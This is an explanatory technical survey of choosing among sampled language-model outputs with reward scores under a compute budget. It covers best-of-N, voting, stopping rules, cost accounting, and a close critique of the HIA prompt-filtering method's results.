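# Steering language model outputs with cheap reward signals under a compute budget

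## Background: choosing among outputs with a score

Steering a language model at inference time, when it is run after training, means getting better answers from it without changing the model. In the most common method, the language model (the response model) writes several candidate answers, a scoring program gives each one a number that stands for its quality, and the user keeps the highest-scoring one. Each call to the response model costs money, and a careful score can too, so there is some interest in scores that cost almost nothing, such as a simple rule or a small trained predictor. Whether a cheap score picks good enough answers to be worth using depends on what it measures and how strongly the user selects on it.

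### Why one prompt gives many answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it (Liu, Shi and Sun, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026).

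Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 as the first token and "It" a probability of 0.3. About six runs in ten will open with "Yes" and three in ten with something like "It depends", and the rest of each answer has to follow from its opening. Long answers hardly ever repeat word for word. Even if each of an answer's 200 tokens had a probability of 0.9, which is generous, that exact answer would appear in only about seven of every ten billion runs.

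Many interfaces have offered a setting called temperature, which makes the draw more or less random. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, yet answers to the same prompt still vary in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. A server processes many users' requests in one batch, and the batch size, which changes with traffic, affects the order in which the chips add up numbers. Computer arithmetic rounds as it goes, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can be enough to change which of two almost equally probable tokens is chosen. This variation is mostly a nuisance, but the variation from random drawing is useful because it supplies the candidates to choose from.

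### Why choose instead of retrain

Changing what a model tends to write requires changing its weights, the numbers learned during training. Companies that sell access to the strongest models mostly don't release the weights, so their customers have to treat the model as a black box that takes in text and returns text.

With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples and the provider trains a private version of the model on them. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of services due for closure, organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the option on 7 May 2026, and the remaining customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. People who run an openly released model on their own machines can still retrain it if they have the data and the hardware.

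A paying customer can still ask the same question eight times and keep one answer, or reword the question first. *Aligning LLMs on a Budget* (Nakamura, Mahmud and colleagues, 2025) works in this setting. It treats the response model as a black box where each call costs money, and adds a prompt optimizer, a language model that rewrites the user's prompt to bring the answer closer to a stated goal. The remaining problem is how to score the candidates.

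### Training a reference reward model

The standard score comes from a model trained on human judgements. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so annotators see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma", while another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The annotator prefers the second answer. In many datasets, a carefully prompted language model does some or all of the labelling instead.

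Developers build the reward model by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. In the usual design, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes it, the model takes in the prompt and the whole answer, keeps the number computed at the answer's last token, and discards the numbers at earlier tokens. A model that scores a prompt together with a complete answer is called a reference reward model.

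Training needs a link between scores and choices, and the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, supplies one. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose the reward model currently gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula predicts that an annotator will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. It is 0.31 if the annotator picked A and 1.31 if the annotator picked B. In the second case, training adjusts the weights to narrow or reverse the gap between the scores. Repeating this over many pairs produces a model whose scores tend to agree with the annotators.

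Scores of 102 and 101 would also have given 0.73, because only the difference between the scores matters. A score of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. This is harmless when picking the best of several answers to one prompt, which requires only a ranking. It can cause problems when comparing scores across prompts, because comparisons within a prompt don't set a common zero point.

Some reward models are trained without paired comparisons. Nakamura and colleagues trained their reference reward models for three attributes of style (complexity, verbosity and coherence) on human ratings from 0 to 4. They used the Bradley–Terry method for a second set of models, which score how closely a text matches a political ideology.

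### Best-of-N and majority voting

With a score in hand, the simplest way to use it is best-of-N:

1. Send the prompt to the response model N times and collect N answers.
2. Compute the score of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

Best-of-N leaves the response model's weights unchanged, so *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, classes it as an inference-time method rather than a form of training. Majority voting needs no scoring model. It samples several answers and returns the most common final answer, which suits questions with answers that can be matched exactly, such as maths problems that end in a number.

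Both procedures can only choose from outputs that have already been sampled. If the response model solves a hard problem once in a hundred tries, sixteen samples will include a correct answer about 15% of the time. The rest of the time, no score can select a correct answer, because none of the samples is correct.

### True reward and proxy reward

Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest score, which may not be the best answer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the true reward, which is the quality somebody wants in the answer, from a proxy reward, which is any computable score that stands in for it.

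The true reward depends on the task. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, give as examples agreement with human preference, passing a proof checker and passing a suite of software tests. The last two are unusual because a machine can measure them on every query, so if a user only wants the tests to pass, there is no gap between the score and the true reward. Helpfulness can't be measured this way, and having a person judge every candidate would defeat the purpose of automatic scoring, so a user who wants a helpful reply has to rely on a proxy.

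A reference reward model is a proxy, however large it is and however many annotators contributed to it. People can easily mistake its scores for the truth because they use it as the standard for judging scores that take less compute. Liu and colleagues define true reward as learned reward plus an error. Picking the answer with the highest learned reward therefore favours both good answers and answers whose learned reward is too high. When N is large enough, these overrated answers can be selected over better ones, so that quality falls while scores keep rising (over-optimisation, or reward hacking).

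### How far selection moves the answers

The usual measure of how strongly a method selects, whatever score it uses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from what the response model would produce unaided. Each returned answer has a ratio, which is the probability that the selection procedure returns it divided by the probability that the response model writes it in a single try. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over all returned answers, and it is zero when selection changes nothing. A small value implies that the response model's existing abilities have mostly survived.

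For best-of-N there is a well-known formula, with natural logarithms:

KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

The formula gives 0 for one draw, 0.64 for four and 1.84 for sixteen. This value grows slowly, roughly with the logarithm of N, while the compute required grows in proportion to N.

If we rank all possible answers by score on a scale from 0 to 1, a single random answer is equally likely to land anywhere. The chance that all N answers land below a point u is u^N, so the best of them has density N·u^(N−1) at u, compared with a density of 1 for a single draw. The logarithm of that ratio is log N + (N−1) log u. For the best of N draws, log u averages −1/N, and substituting this gives the formula, log N − (N−1)/N. The formula doesn't depend on the quality of the score, so an excellent reward model and an arbitrary ranking of answers move the distribution equally far, though in different directions.

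This formula is an upper bound on the KL divergence, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. Papers had quoted it as exact for years. Their counterexample is a model with only two possible answers, both equally likely. However many draws one makes, selection can at most return the better answer every time, so the true KL divergence is at most log 2, about 0.69, while the formula gives 1.84 at N = 16.

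The formula overshoots when answers can repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that if no single answer has a probability above δ, the overshoot is at most 2N(N−1)δ. With sixteen draws and no answer likelier than one in a billion, that is less than one millionth. The formula is therefore accurate for paragraphs of prose but poor for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions. The same paper shows that, judged by the score used for selection, the best of N draws beats a fresh single answer at most N/(N+1) of the time, which is 80% for four draws and 94% for sixteen.

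### Two senses of "heuristic reward"

The phrase "heuristic reward model" comes from Nakamura and colleagues. Their model uses only the prompt and the name of the response model to predict the score an answer would get, before that answer exists. A reference reward model would take in the answer instead of the name. "Response-blind reward model" is a plainer name for a heuristic reward model.

The term "heuristic" is misleading here because it suggests a rule of thumb, and these predictors are trained models. Nakamura and colleagues trained each one on roughly 100,000 to 200,000 examples, by much the same method as the reference reward models. Both kinds use the same network, a 500-million-parameter version of the language model ModernBERT. They take similar compute to run, and Nakamura and colleagues treat the compute used for scoring as negligible throughout. A reference reward model needs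 a finished answer, which requires a call to the response model that counts against the budget, whereas a response-blind one needs only a prompt.

Nakamura and colleagues accept that leaving out the answer may make the score less accurate. However much training is done, the prediction is also a single number for a given prompt and response model, so it cannot be used to compare answers to the same prompt. It can only rank prompts, and their method, HIA, uses it to filter rewritten prompts before generating any answers.

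In the wider sense, a heuristic reward is any proxy reward that takes much less compute than a reference reward model's score. This includes a rule about format or length, a vote among answers, a measure of the response model's own confidence, and the response-blind predictor. Huang and colleagues similarly note that the imperfect score in their analysis may come from the response model itself.

### Where a cheap score can act

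*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) sorts existing methods by whether they work on whole answers, segments of an answer, or single tokens. Segment and token methods both act on an unfinished answer, and prompts can be filtered before generation starts. A score can therefore be used to save compute at three points: before an answer is generated, while it is being generated, and after it is complete.

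Methods that work with unfinished answers need the most access to the model, and providers have been restricting that access. To abandon weak openings and continue from a strong one, a method must give the model the start of its own answer, a technique called prefill. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), using prefill or setting the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released on 7 October. Confidence measures often need the token probabilities, which interfaces supply as logarithms ("logprobs"). In an OpenAI developer-forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series, though GPT-5.1 did return some. None of these restrictions apply to people who run an open model on their own hardware.

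| The score acts on | What it saves | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, before any answer | Whole calls to the response model for the rejected prompts | Text in and text out, plus a prompt optimizer to write the variants |
| Partial answers | The unwritten remainder of each abandoned answer | Control over generation: stopping midway and, for some methods, prefill or token probabilities |
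| Finished answers | The reference reward model's work, but none of the writing | Text in and text out; token probabilities for some confidence measures |

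## Counting the cost of a query and deciding how many samples to draw

A single query can involve four kinds of call. The prompt optimizer writes W rewrites of the user's prompt, a cheap score rates S candidates, the response model writes K answers, and a reference reward model scores R of those answers. The total cost is

C = W·c_rewrite + S·c_cheap + K·c_answer + R·c_reference,

where each c is the average cost of one call of that kind. Plain best-of-N has only the last two terms, with K = R = N, and majority voting has only the answer term. For a call to a language model, the cost is the number of tokens the model reads times the input price, plus the number it writes times the output price.

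Papers often leave out the scoring terms. *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery* (2026) counts only the candidates that the language model writes, on the grounds that selecting and checking them takes little compute or the same amount for every method. This is reasonable when a 500-million-parameter scorer reads answers from a 70-billion-parameter model, as in the experiments of Nakamura and colleagues. It is less reasonable for some of the experiments on *BEACON*, a rule for deciding when to stop sampling (Wan, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In those experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model scored maths answers from a 3-billion-parameter model, so scoring an answer took roughly twenty times as much arithmetic as generating it. An 8-billion-parameter reward model did almost as well (32.0% of problems solved against 32.8%), but counting only samples hides the difference in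 compute between the two reward models.

### What each unit leaves out

The simplest unit for measuring a query's cost is the token. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) defines token cost as all the tokens generated for a query, including intermediate reasoning. This definition excludes the tokens a model reads and counts a token from a small model the same as one from a large model.

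Measuring cost in dollars fixes both problems, but providers can change their prices while the work stays the same. Many providers also give large discounts for calls submitted in bulk, which help someone tuning a system in advance but not a user waiting for a reply. People who run their own hardware pay by the hour, so their cost per answer depends on how busy the machines are.

A count of arithmetic operations doesn't depend on prices and can be compared across models of different sizes. For one model on one task, with answers of bounded length, it grows in proportion to the number of samples, so counting either operations or samples will do. The operation count mainly leaves out memory. *Improving Test-Time Scaling with Adaptive Looped Transformers* (2026) counts matrix multiplications and explicitly excludes memory traffic, token sampling and server overhead.

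Memory matters because a chip that is writing a new token has to read back stored data about every earlier token, known as the key-value cache. This can take longer than the arithmetic. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, propose a cost that includes both:

operations = 2NPL + 2rNDL₀L + rNDL²

memory reads = 2DL₀L + NDL²

cost = operations + I × memory reads.

N is the number of samples, P is the number of parameters, L is the length of an answer, and L₀ is the length of the prompt. D is the size of the cache per token, r is a constant that depends on the model's design, and I is the number of operations the chip can do in the time it takes to read one unit of memory. The first memory term doesn't include N because all the samples share the prompt's cache. The L² terms quadruple when the length of the answers doubles.

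Small models have large caches for their size. The open model Qwen3-0.6B is 1.2 gigabytes but needs 3.5 gigabytes of cache for 32,000 tokens, while the much larger Qwen3-32B needs only 8 gigabytes for the same text. When Sadhukhan and colleagues counted only arithmetic, drawing many samples from a small model appeared to be the most efficient way to reach high accuracy on competition maths problems. Once they included memory, drawing fewer samples from a 14-billion-parameter model was more efficient. They counted a problem as solved if any sample was correct, so these results don't account for mistakes in choosing among samples. Memory also matters much less for a reply of a few hundred tokens than for the long reasoning in these tests.

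Waiting time doesn't measure how much compute a query uses. If a server has spare capacity, sixteen answers generated in parallel take about as long as the longest of them, but use sixteen times the compute of one. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) points out that waiting time also depends on other people's requests. Drawing answers one at a time can halve the number of samples and still make the user wait several times longer than drawing them in parallel.

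### What prompt rewriting costs in answers

In the main setting of HIA, the method of Nakamura and colleagues, the prompt optimizer writes 128 rewrites, a response-blind reward model picks one, and the response model answers it once. Each rewrite can have up to 256 tokens and the answer up to 512. If every output reaches its cap, the rewrites come to 128 × 256 = 32,768 tokens, which is as many as 64 answers. The same money would therefore pay for plain best-of-M, with

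M = 1 + 64 × (optimizer price per token ÷ response price per token).

| Optimizer price ÷ response price | M for the same money | How often the best of M outscores one fresh answer (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 98% |
| 1/8 | 9 | 90% |
| 1/64 | 2 | 67% |

Rewriting should be compared against the row that matches the user's prices. Nakamura and colleagues used the same 70-billion-parameter model in both roles, which corresponds to the top row. Their comparisons matched the number of calls of each kind, and the baseline without rewriting drew one answer in this setting, although equal spending would have allowed 65. The experiment can therefore show that a filter picks well among existing rewrites, but not that generating them was worth the cost. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a prompt optimizer can often be small enough to run locally or cheaply, and for a small enough optimizer,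 the bottom row is the relevant comparison.

The calculation counts only output tokens, at their caps. If rewrites average 64 tokens and answers still run to 512, the factor of 64 falls to 16. If the response model reasons at length and writes 8,192 tokens per answer, all 128 rewrites at their cap cost as much as four answers, even at equal prices. Counting input tokens would raise the relative cost of rewrites, since the optimizer has to read its instructions and the original prompt before writing each short rewrite.

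### Choosing the prompt and the number of samples together

A prompt that works well for a single answer may be a poor choice for someone who plans to draw ten. Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models*, propose a framework called IAPO that chooses a prompt from a fixed list and the number of samples N at the same time. For best-of-N, it maximises the average over queries of

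utility = (highest weighted score among the N answers) − w × (total cost of the N answers).

The weighted score combines objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness in proportions the user chooses, and w is the weight the user puts on cost. The highest score rises more and more slowly as N grows, while the cost rises in proportion to N, so each prompt has a best N, which gets smaller as w grows. For majority voting, the score is 1 if the correct answer wins the vote and 0 if it loses. If it ties for first place, the score is 1 divided by the number of tied answers.

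Mahmud and colleagues give an example with two prompts and two queries. Prompt 1 leads to a correct answer 40% of the time on one query and 90% on the other. Prompt 2 succeeds 62% of the time on both. If each query has only one possible wrong answer, the chances of winning the vote are:

| Samples | Prompt 1, harder query | Prompt 1, easier query | Prompt 1, average | Prompt 2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
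| 1 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 62% |
| 3 | 35% | 97% | 66% | 68% |
| 10 | 27% | 99.9% | 63% | 77% |

Voting pushes a success rate above one half towards 100% and a rate below one half towards zero. With ten samples, Prompt 1 gains about ten points on the easier query but loses about thirteen on the harder one. Prompt 2 gains on both and is ahead from three samples onwards. Nine samples would do exactly as well as ten here, because there are two possible answers and ties are split evenly. The size of Prompt 2's lead depends on how often wrong answers agree with each other. If wrong answers were all different, ten samples would give Prompt 1 an average success rate of about 98% and Prompt 2 about 99.9%. A similar reversal happened on MATH, a set of maths problems, with Llama-3.3-70B as the response model. The best of three handwritten prompts for a single answer fell behind another as the number of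 votes grew.

Finding the best combination by testing each one separately would take a great many calls, since 25 prompts and values of N from 1 to 32 make 800 pairs. Mahmud and colleagues use an elimination algorithm called PSST (prompt scaling via sequential trimming), which goes as follows:

1. Split the training budget, measured in answers, equally over a number of rounds. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of pairs, rounded up, which is ten for 800 pairs.
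2. For each surviving prompt, find the largest N that still survives with it. Draw that many answers to each of several random training queries, with the same number of queries for every prompt.
3. Reuse these answers for the smaller values of N. A set of 32 answers is one trial of N = 32, two trials of N = 16 and 32 trials of N = 1. The same answers also serve for every set of user priorities, because only the weights differ.
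4. For each set of priorities, rank the surviving pairs by average utility and delete the worse half.
5. Start the next round, and continue until one pair is left for each set of priorities.

With a budget of 20,000 answers, each round gets 2,000. In the first round, 25 prompts with 32 answers each use 800 per query, so the round covers only two queries per prompt, which is little evidence for deleting half the pairs. Later rounds have more evidence because 2,000 answers cover more queries once some prompts and large values of N have dropped out. Mahmud and colleagues also recommend pooling the data from all rounds so far. They prove that the chance of ending with the wrong pair falls exponentially as the budget grows.

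The experiments tested IAPO on six tasks. MATH and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, used majority voting, and a dialogue task and a summarisation task used best-of-N. The other two were synthetic, one for each selection method. For the four real tasks, Llama-3.3-70B wrote 128 answers in advance for every pair of prompt and query, and the experiments drew from distributions fitted to the answers' scores. IAPO's cost-adjusted utility was up to 50% higher than that of a method that optimised only the prompt, and up to 25% higher than when prompt and N were optimised separately. The 25% is more informative because the prompt-only method always returned a single answer, so part of the 50% is the ordinary benefit of drawing more than one.

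A shortcut called Top-K screening uses a fifth of the budget to test every prompt with single answers, then runs PSST on the K best prompts. It found good policies faster than full PSST when the training budget was small, and matched or beat it on three of the four real tasks. But keeping only one prompt was competitive only on CommonsenseQA and did especially badly on summarisation. In the voting example, this screening would keep Prompt 1 and discard the prompt that wins with ten samples. Mahmud and colleagues note that one can construct tasks where screening fails for any K smaller than the full list, so it is best used when the budget is too small for the full search.

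### Giving harder queries more samples

IAPO chooses one number of samples, N, for each combination of task and priorities, so easy queries get as many samples as hard ones. If each answer to a query is correct with probability p, the chance that at least one of N is correct is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Reaching 90% takes 7 samples when p is 0.3 and 45 when p is 0.05, but p is hard to estimate before drawing the samples.

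*Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) estimates it with a process reward model, a model trained to score the intermediate steps of an answer. The raw scores were nearly all in the same narrow range, so they did not show which questions needed more samples. Calibration, which adjusts predictions to match observed success rates, made them useful for this. The same experiment still used the raw scores to pick the final answer, so a score can evidently be good enough to rank answers even if it is useless for setting N.

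For models that reason before answering, the length of the reasoning is another setting to choose. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) found in *When More Thinking Hurts* that the best budget on a set of maths problems ranged from 1,000 tokens for the easiest to 7,500 for the hardest. On harder competition problems, the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model rose from 28.2% with 500 tokens to 55.8% with 12,000, then fell to 54.9% with 16,000 as the model increasingly abandoned correct answers.

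When many prompts arrive together, a system can shift samples from some prompts to others. Damani and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict how much each prompt would gain from extra samples, but such a predictor needs retraining for every new subject area, response model or budget. *AdaBoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) avoids this training by first drawing a few answers to every prompt. It uses their scores to estimate each prompt's score distribution, then assigns the remaining samples one by one, each to the prompt with the largest expected gain.

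In one example, two prompts have success rates of 95% and 5%, and the budget is 50 answers. With an even split, 1.72 prompts on average get at least one success, and nearly all the failures are on the second prompt. Drawing ten answers for each prompt and then giving the other thirty to whichever has no success yet raises the average to 1.87. Real prompts rarely differ that much. Across 12 combinations of response model and reward model, AdaBoN beat an even split of the same budget and was competitive with even splits of budgets 20% larger. As Jacobson and colleagues observe, it has no advantage for a query that arrives alone, because it always uses the full budget and takes two rounds to do so.

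### Forecasting from the upper tail

AdaBoN estimates a distribution by smoothing the scores it has seen. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, object that this extrapolates poorly to scores higher than any seen so far, which are exactly what a large N is supposed to find. They assume that the top of the distribution follows a normal curve, and make no assumption about the shape of the rest. From a small number m of scores, they take the top tenth and compute its mean and variance. They then work out the centre μ and spread σ of the normal curve whose top tenth has that mean and variance. The forecast for the best of N answers is

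μ + σ·E(N),

where E(N) is the average maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred.

Suppose the fit gives μ = 1 and σ = 0.5 for one prompt, and μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 for another. The forecasts are 1.77 and 2.04 with ten samples, and 2.25 and 3.01 with a hundred. Going from ten to a hundred samples raises the forecast about twice as much for the second prompt, so extra compute should go to that prompt even though the centre of its curve is lower. The forecasting error scales roughly as √(log N / m), so forecasting far ahead adds little error, but having few scores adds a lot. With m = 40, one of the best settings in the paper, only four scores go into the fit.

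Li and colleagues also apply the forecast to unfinished answers. Their search generates several openings of 100 tokens, completes each one m times, and spends the rest of the budget on the opening with the highest forecast. In one test on 30 competition problems with a budget of 300 answers per problem, the best scores added up to 59.5, against 36.9 for plain best-of-N. With 500 answers, choosing openings by their forecasts gave 91.2, against 61.5 for choosing them by their average scores. Li and colleagues mainly measured reward-model scores, even though the problems have checkable answers, so these totals don't show how many more problems the search solved. The method also needs an interface that lets it continue from an opening.

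### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its price

For a query that arrives alone, the remaining option is to stop early. In 1979 the economist Martin Weitzman solved a puzzle known as Pandora's box, in which a player pays to open boxes with random prizes and keeps only the best prize found. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each answer as a box and its score as the prize. If the distribution of scores is known, the optimal rule is to keep drawing until some answer reaches a fixed threshold τ. This threshold is the score at which the expected gain from one more answer equals its price c:

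average of max(v − τ, 0) = c,

where v is the score of a fresh answer.

The threshold is easy to compute if we replace each score by its rank, from 0 to 1, among all the answers the response model might give to that prompt. Suppose the best answer so far has rank u. A new answer beats it with probability 1 − u, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − u)/2. The expected gain is therefore (1 − u)²/2, which equals c when u = 1 − √(2c).

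If each answer carries a penalty of 0.005 on this scale, the threshold is 0.9. One answer in ten reaches it, so the user draws ten on average, for an average rank of 0.95. Fixed best-of-N needs 19 answers for the same average because it keeps drawing even after an answer reaches the threshold. Stopping at the threshold saves 47% of the answers here and 1/2 − 1/(2N) in general, which is always less than half. These calculations assume that the score accurately measures quality. When the score is flawed, true quality may peak at some smaller N, and *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves that in the simplest such case, once one more sample stops helping, further samples never help.

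In practice the score distribution is unknown and has to be estimated during sampling. Kalayci and colleagues fit a curve to the upper half of the scores drawn so far, use it to compute a deliberately high estimate of the threshold, and stop when the best answer's score passes that estimate. They tested this rule on 200 prompts with four response models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and two reward models. It needed 15% to 35% fewer answers than fixed best-of-N to reach the same quality, and the reduction was largest at the strictest quality targets.

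BEACON assumes instead that scores follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. It first draws three answers, then updates its estimates after each new one and stops when the expected gain from another answer falls below the penalty set for drawing it. It draws more answers when scores vary widely. On maths problems with Qwen2.5-7B, it solved 54.0% using 6.5 answers on average, while best-of-32 solved 55.2%. With the weaker Llama-3.2-3B, it solved 32.8% using 15.8 answers, against 33.4% for best-of-32. Wan and colleagues report a reduction of up to 80%, but that is relative to a fixed 32 draws, and a fixed eight might have come close to the same accuracy. The 15% to 35% reduction reported by Kalayci and colleagues is a better guide to how much adaptive stopping reduces sampling, because they compared it with the fixed N that gave equal quality.

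Drawing answers one at a time is slow, however. Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches. After the first, they look at the rank u of the best answer and at how long the batch took, which helps to predict how long another would take. A second batch of N answers has an expected gain of

N/(N+1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N+1),

and they draw it only if this exceeds the predicted cost of the answers and the waiting combined. If u is 0.8, for example, five more answers would add 0.077 on average. At 0.005 each they cost 0.025, so they are worth drawing if the expected wait costs less than 0.052.

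In simulations that matched the quality of best-of-40 and ignored waiting time, this rule needed 10.1% fewer answers. With a known score distribution, the saving would have been 25.0%, or 48.75% if answers were also drawn one at a time. Estimation error therefore removes more than half of the possible two-batch saving. With waiting time included, the results depended heavily on the server. When a second of waiting counted as much as 100 answers and larger batches took proportionally longer, the rule cut the combined total of answers and waiting time by 28.2%. It saved nothing compared with drawing all 40 answers at once when large batches took no longer than small ones.

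## Filtering prompts before any answer is written

Rules for stopping early can save compute only after a few finished answers have been scored. HIA (heuristic-guided inference-time alignment), the method of Nakamura and colleagues, starts saving sooner because it filters prompts before any answer is written. The filter therefore uses no information from the answers, which limits how much it can gain.

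### How HIA works

1. The prompt optimizer writes N rewrites of the user's prompt, all aimed at a stated goal, such as a very detailed answer.
2. Response-blind reward models predict the scores that an answer to each rewrite would get.
3. The filter keeps the K rewrites with the best predictions and drops the rest.
4. The response model answers each of those K rewrites once.
5. Reference reward models score the K answers, and the user gets the best one.

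When K is 1, the last step has nothing to choose between, so the cheap filter makes the whole decision.

The optimizer's instructions include a worked example in which the user asks how to start a company and the goal is maximum verbosity with a slight right-wing slant. The example rewrite repeats the question and adds a request for a highly detailed explanation with examples of companies that fit that ideology. In a sample run, the owner of a medical spa wanted instructions for a body-contouring device, and the goal was maximum coherence. The winning rewrite included a request for steps that were "clear, and logically organized", each one concise and connected to the next. Rewrites can also drift from the user's request. One of the top five candidates in this run was about how to "set up the company", apparently carried over from the worked example.

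The same filter can be used in searches that run in rounds. In beam search, the optimizer writes a batch of rewrites, the search keeps the best W of them (the beam), and the optimizer writes a new batch for each survivor. The optimizer receives the earlier rewrites and their scores, so it can build on what worked. Greedy search is beam search with W = 1, usually with more rounds. Nakamura and colleagues ran beam search for two rounds with two beams and greedy search for four rounds, with 32 rewrites per beam in each round. Both searches produce 128 rewrites in total, the same number that plain best-of-N produces all at once.

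### Goals, and how close an answer comes to them

HIA aims for target scores, whereas for most scores used in best-of-N, higher is better. The user sets a goal vector, which lists the desired level of one or more attributes. The style attributes (complexity, verbosity and coherence) range from 0 to 4, and the political ones (left, centre and right) from 0 to 5. A user who wants a short, expert and well-organised answer might ask for complexity 3, verbosity 1 and coherence 4.

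Nakamura and colleagues measure closeness in three ways. Goal completion is 1 if every attribute matches exactly and 0 otherwise. The maximum error is the largest gap on any attribute. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared gaps. For the goal above, three possible answers would compare as follows:

| Complexity, verbosity, coherence | Goal completed | Maximum error | Euclidean distance |
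|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 4 | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 3, 2 | No | 2 | 3.46 |
| 3, 4, 4 | No | 3 | 3.00 |

Of the last two answers, the one that is moderately wrong on everything is better by maximum error, but the one that is right on two attributes and far too long is better by Euclidean distance. With a single attribute, the two measures are equal.

### Training the response-blind models

Each reference reward model has a response-blind partner. According to the paper's appendix, both use ModernBERT-large, with 396 million parameters, though the main text gives 500 million. The response-blind partner takes the response model's name as an input, so it can serve several response models if its training data covers them.

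The reference models for style learned from HelpSteer, a public collection of about 55,000 answers that people rated on five attributes. Nakamura and colleagues left out helpfulness and correctness because the models trained on them were noisy. The political models learned from pairs of Reddit texts. Their raw scores followed a bell curve, so Nakamura and colleagues rescaled the scores to spread evenly over the range.

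The response-blind models needed about 100,000 examples for each style attribute and 200,000 for each political one. HelpSteer contains fewer than that, so many of the examples must have required new answers. A per-query budget doesn't count these answers. Generating 100,000 answers for training adds a tenth of an answer per query over a million queries, but ten answers per query over 10,000. Each new response model requires new examples, although a user who knows in advance which model to steer can generate answers from that model alone.

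### What the experiments found

Nakamura and colleagues ran three sets of 100 prompts with randomly drawn goals, using Llama-3.3-70B in both roles, 128 rewrites and at most 16 answers. For comparison, they replaced the filter with a random choice of K rewrites. With one attribute in the goal and K = 1, the goal completion rates were:

| Method | Style, random choice | Style, filter | Political, random choice | Political, filter |
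|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 24.0% | 31.0% | 17.0% | 20.7% |
| Beam search | 25.3% | 30.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% |
| Greedy search | 26.7% | 30.0% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
| Original prompt, one answer | 21.7% | – | 17.7% | – |

The paper's headline improvement of 29% is a relative increase, from 24% to 31%. On political goals, the filter helped best-of-N but lowered the completion rate for both searches.

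Chance accounts for much of these rates. The goals are uniform over five levels for style and six for politics, so an answer that ignores the goal matches it 20% or 16.7% of the time, respectively. The unmodified prompts score close to that, as expected. Random rewrites barely do better in best-of-N, at 24% for style and 17% for politics. Some goals are also nearly impossible to reach. One in five coherence goals is 0, which means something like gibberish, and a well-trained response model rarely writes that.

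The samples are small for differences of this size. If all 300 prompts count as independent trials, the difference between two rates near 25% has a margin of error of about seven points. The best-of-N gain on style is at that margin, and every other difference in the table is within it, including the drops on political goals. Using the same prompts and goals for both filters may make the comparison somewhat more precise.

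Some results also appear to come from fewer than three sets. An average of three whole-number percentages must be a multiple of one third, but two of the reported averages for longer goals are 4.50% and 1.50%. The 31% has a standard deviation of 3.00, which fits two sets scoring 28% and 34%. Three whole numbers averaging 31 can't have that standard deviation under the formula that fits the neighbouring results.

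Distance gives more consistent evidence that the filter has an effect. At K = 1, the filter reduced the average Euclidean distance in 17 of 18 comparisons, which covered both domains, the three search methods, and goals with one, two or three attributes. The exception was greedy search with one political attribute. The comparisons share prompts and predictors, so they aren't independent tests, but such consistency would be surprising if the filter were useless. The reductions are modest, however. For best-of-N on one style attribute, the average error fell from 1.31 levels to 1.24, while an answer that always scored 2 would have an average error of 1.2 without any steering.

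The random filter is an inefficient baseline because it generates 128 rewrites and picks one at random, which gives the same result as writing only one.

The reference reward models, not people, scored the final answers, and the response-blind models were trained to predict those same scores. The results therefore show how well the filter predicts a reference reward model's scores, and users whose preferences differ from those scores may not see the same improvement. Nakamura and colleagues also assume that the response model never refuses a request, and they chose a Llama model partly because that family refused less often than other local models on a safety benchmark.

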